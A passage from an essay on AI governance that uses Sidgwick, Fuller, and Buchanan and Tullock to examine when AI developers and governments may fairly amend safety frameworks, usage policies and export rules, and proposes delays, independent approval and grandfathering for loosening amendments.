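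Sidgwick also noticed that promises to a whole community can lose their force. If people keep interpreting an official oath loosely, everyone may eventually treat it as a formality, and taking it in that sense is then no longer dishonest. The same could happen to safety frameworks. If every developer revised its framework as a threshold approached, readers would learn to treat these documents as descriptions of current plans rather than as commitments. Later revisions would mislead fewer people, but the frameworks would no longer reassure anyone.

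### Retroactive and constantly changing rules

Legal philosophy adds the point of view of people who live under someone else's rules. In *The Morality of Law*, Lon Fuller (1964) described eight ways to fail to make law. According to the summary in *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008), he illustrated them with an inept king, Rex, who can fail by abusing retroactive legislation or by changing the rules so often that his subjects cannot plan around them.

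In the strictest sense, a retroactive rule changes the legal status of past actions. None of the AI cases clearly involves such a rule. Anthropic's new usage policy governed use from 12 November 2026, and the Fable 5 directive restricted access only after the government issued it. But a rule for the future can still ruin an earlier investment, as when a customer has to redesign a robot it has already built around Claude. Such a rule may be justified, but it raises part of the same concern, because the customer could not have designed the robot with the rule in mind.

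A developer can also loosen a rule retroactively, by missing a requirement, weakening it, and then citing the new wording to show that it complies. Anthropic avoided this in October 2024 by disclosing its failures under the old policy when it published the new one. Under SB 53, companies cannot use the new wording to excuse an earlier failure.

Customers have to obey a usage policy, so frequent changes put them in the position of Rex's subjects. A developer writes its own safety framework and also has to follow it, so it cannot easily be caught out by its own changes. Frequent changes to a framework instead make it harder for employees and outside reviewers to hold the developer to a stable standard. A reviewer who started with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would have had to check four sets of amendments within five months.

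Fuller's list supports some changes. Rex also fails if he demands things that people cannot do, or if his officials do not apply the rules as announced. If Anthropic was right that no company could build the later safeguards alone, keeping the requirement would have been a defect of the first kind. A company's practice can also differ from its written policy because the company has become stricter, as when Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait without adding it to the policy.

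### The cases compared

In this table, the trigger is the event that made each rule matter in practice, such as a release, a breach or a legal deadline.

| Change | Other party | Direction | Date relative to the trigger | Notice | Who approved it | Remedy for the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's insider security rule, May 2025 | The public | Loosened | Eight days before the first release under ASL-3 | None known | Anthropic's board, in consultation with the Trust | Public criticism |
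| Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026 | The public | Loosened overall | Less than nine months before Anthropic declared a higher threshold met | Reasons published the same day | Anthropic's board, in consultation with the Trust | Public criticism |
| OpenAI's research safeguards, August 2026 | The public | Tightened | After the Hugging Face breach, before Astra's Critical designation | Immediate effect | OpenAI | Little, unless a court orders changes |
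| Export controls on Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic and its customers | Tightened | Three days after launch, once officials knew of the bypass | About 90 minutes according to a source at Anthropic, none for customers | The Commerce Secretary | Lawsuits, and partial refunds for some subscribers |
| The Department of War's demand for all lawful uses, February 2026 | Anthropic | Would have loosened limits on the department | About 11 months after it began using Claude Gov | Three days for the final demand | Nobody, because Anthropic refused | Lawsuits, with opposite results |
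| OpenAI's surveillance clauses, March 2026 | The Department of War | Tightened limits on the department | Three days after the deal | Negotiated | Both parties agreed the wording, but neither announced a signing | Usual contract remedies, once binding |
| Anthropic's usage policy, November 2026 | Customers | Both | No single trigger | 35 days | Anthropic | Leaving, usually without a refund, with stronger rights in the EU |
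| Meta's Llama licences, 2024 | Downloaders | Both | At each new release | Not needed for existing copies | Meta | Keeping the old copy |
| The EU's high-risk rules, July 2026 | Companies, and the people their systems assess | Loosened | Six days before the original start date | About eight months from the proposal | EU legislators | Mainly political |

The public had the weakest position in the cases that concerned severe risks. It had no role in approving the framework changes and got little or no notice of them. Customers, by contrast, got at least a month's notice of a new usage policy, and downloaders could ignore a new licence by keeping their old copy. These differences follow from the legal form of each commitment, not from how much harm a bad change could do.

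### Why the direction of a change does not settle the matter

A rule that developers may always tighten a commitment but never loosen one would be wrong in several of these cases. It would, however, stop companies from escaping a promise at the last minute, which matters because safety frameworks protect people who have no say in them.

Tightening the terms can be unfair to people who relied on the earlier ones, such as the security teams that lost access to Mythos 5 or a customer with a robot built around Claude. How unfair it is depends on how much they invested, how easily they can switch, and what the supplier told them beforehand.

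Customers' reliance on a model is a good reason to give them notice, a refund or a temporary substitute, but seldom a reason to keep an unsafe service running. A business that builds on a model after clear warnings that access may stop is in a similar position to someone who builds on a flood plain. If developers and governments never withdrew a model that many firms depended on, firms would have less reason to prepare for a withdrawal, and dangerous models would become harder to remove.

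Some loosening is also reasonable, because rules can be mistaken. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval and narrowed its ban on personalised political messages, it could explain how each new rule would serve the original purpose better or avoid needless harm. It explained the insider security change less completely.

In other cases, people disagree about whether a change loosens or tightens a commitment. The department wanted to loosen the limits on its use of Claude, but for Anthropic this meant having to supply the model for more purposes. Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons was easier to reach in one respect and harder in another.

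Whether a change tightens or loosens safety practices still matters as a starting point. A developer that wrongly tightens its own testing can usually reverse the decision later after losing some time and money, but one that wrongly loosens security cannot get a model's weights back if someone steals them. It therefore makes sense to let developers tighten their safety practices immediately and to require more time and stronger reasons for loosening them. If tightening takes something from customers, the developer can compensate them without delaying an urgent safeguard.

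### Designing an amendment procedure

A developer can state in advance what would justify a change without undermining the commitment, because a rule with specific exceptions is still a rule. OpenAI's clause on competitors, for example, names the event that would let the company adjust its safeguards. Anthropic could have written in 2023 that its promise to pause would lapse if governments had not set common rules by a certain date. The promise might have impressed fewer people, but those relying on it would have known its terms. A general right to revise the policy at any time gives them much less information.

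Delaying the effect of an amendment would deal more directly with last-minute changes. Suppose Anthropic had applied a 30-day delay to any amendment that might loosen its policy:

| Amendment published | Would have taken effect | Next major release |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025, insider security | 13 June 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 |
| 26 May 2026, novel weapons | 25 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 |
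| 8 July 2026, automated research | 7 August 2026 | Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 |

All of these models would have been released under the earlier wording. Anthropic could have avoided this by publishing each amendment sooner, but then critics would have had a month to respond before the release. If an amendment loosens a threshold in one way and tightens it in another, the developer could apply both wordings during the delay and treat a model as past the threshold if it meets either one.

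A delay keeps a mistaken rule in force for longer, and a patient company can wait it out. Delaying an urgent safeguard would also be dangerous, so the delay should apply only to changes that loosen the commitments. An outside body could shorten it in an emergency, for example if a faulty filter were blocking medical work.

Outside approval raises the question of how many people should have to agree. Buchanan and Tullock argued that requiring more members of a group to approve a decision makes each member less likely to suffer from one she opposes, but it also means more time and bargaining. Agreement becomes much harder to reach near unanimity, because everyone can then demand a reward for their consent. They expected people to accept this difficulty when a decision could take away established rights, and to prefer a quicker procedure for ordinary business. As an example, they cited zoning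 boards that may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours before changing how an owner can use a piece of land.

An AI developer could sort its amendments the same way. Management could correct an unclear sentence or add a safeguard. If a model might soon reach the threshold relevant to a safety commitment, an independent body would have to approve any loosening of that commitment. Customers who lost something they had paid for could choose between the new terms and a refund.

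A suitable body to approve amendments is hard to find because it needs access to confidential evidence, enough expertise to understand it, and no stake in the release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has some of these qualities and already approves certain decisions, so Anthropic could extend its powers to amendments. But the Trust would be a weak check if thezvi is right that the founders and employees can together overrule it. The outside organisations now working inside OpenAI have technical expertise, but their agreements do not cover whether the company follows its own commitments.

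An independent body could also grant waivers, as in the invented example. A waiver lets one model go ahead and leaves the rule in place for the next, so it does less damage than an amendment when a sound rule produces a bad result in an unusual case. The body should publish its reasons, because otherwise outsiders could not tell a careful exception from a favour.

The most direct protection is to keep applying the old rules to models already near a threshold. But "near" is hard to define, because the developer usually decides how close a model is. A date would be easier to check. Any model whose pre-training began before an amendment could stay under the old rules, unless the new ones were stricter. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything developed from the same large pre-training run as one model, and a similar rule could stop a company from escaping the old rules by renaming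 a model.

A company might then have to apply several versions of its policy at once, much as OpenAI serves models trained under different versions of its Model Spec. That would be a nuisance, but few models are likely to be near a threshold. If an old requirement turned out to be useless, the company could ask the independent body to waive it.

None of these measures would work if a developer could abolish them overnight. The amendment procedure therefore needs at least as much protection as the commitments, which raises the question of who may change the procedure. Buchanan and Tullock faced the same regress over who chooses the rules for choosing rules, and they set it aside by assuming that everyone agrees at the first stage. A developer cannot assume that, but it can give up sole control of the procedure by signing a contract with an outside body or by supporting a law that sets minimum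 terms for changing a safety framework.
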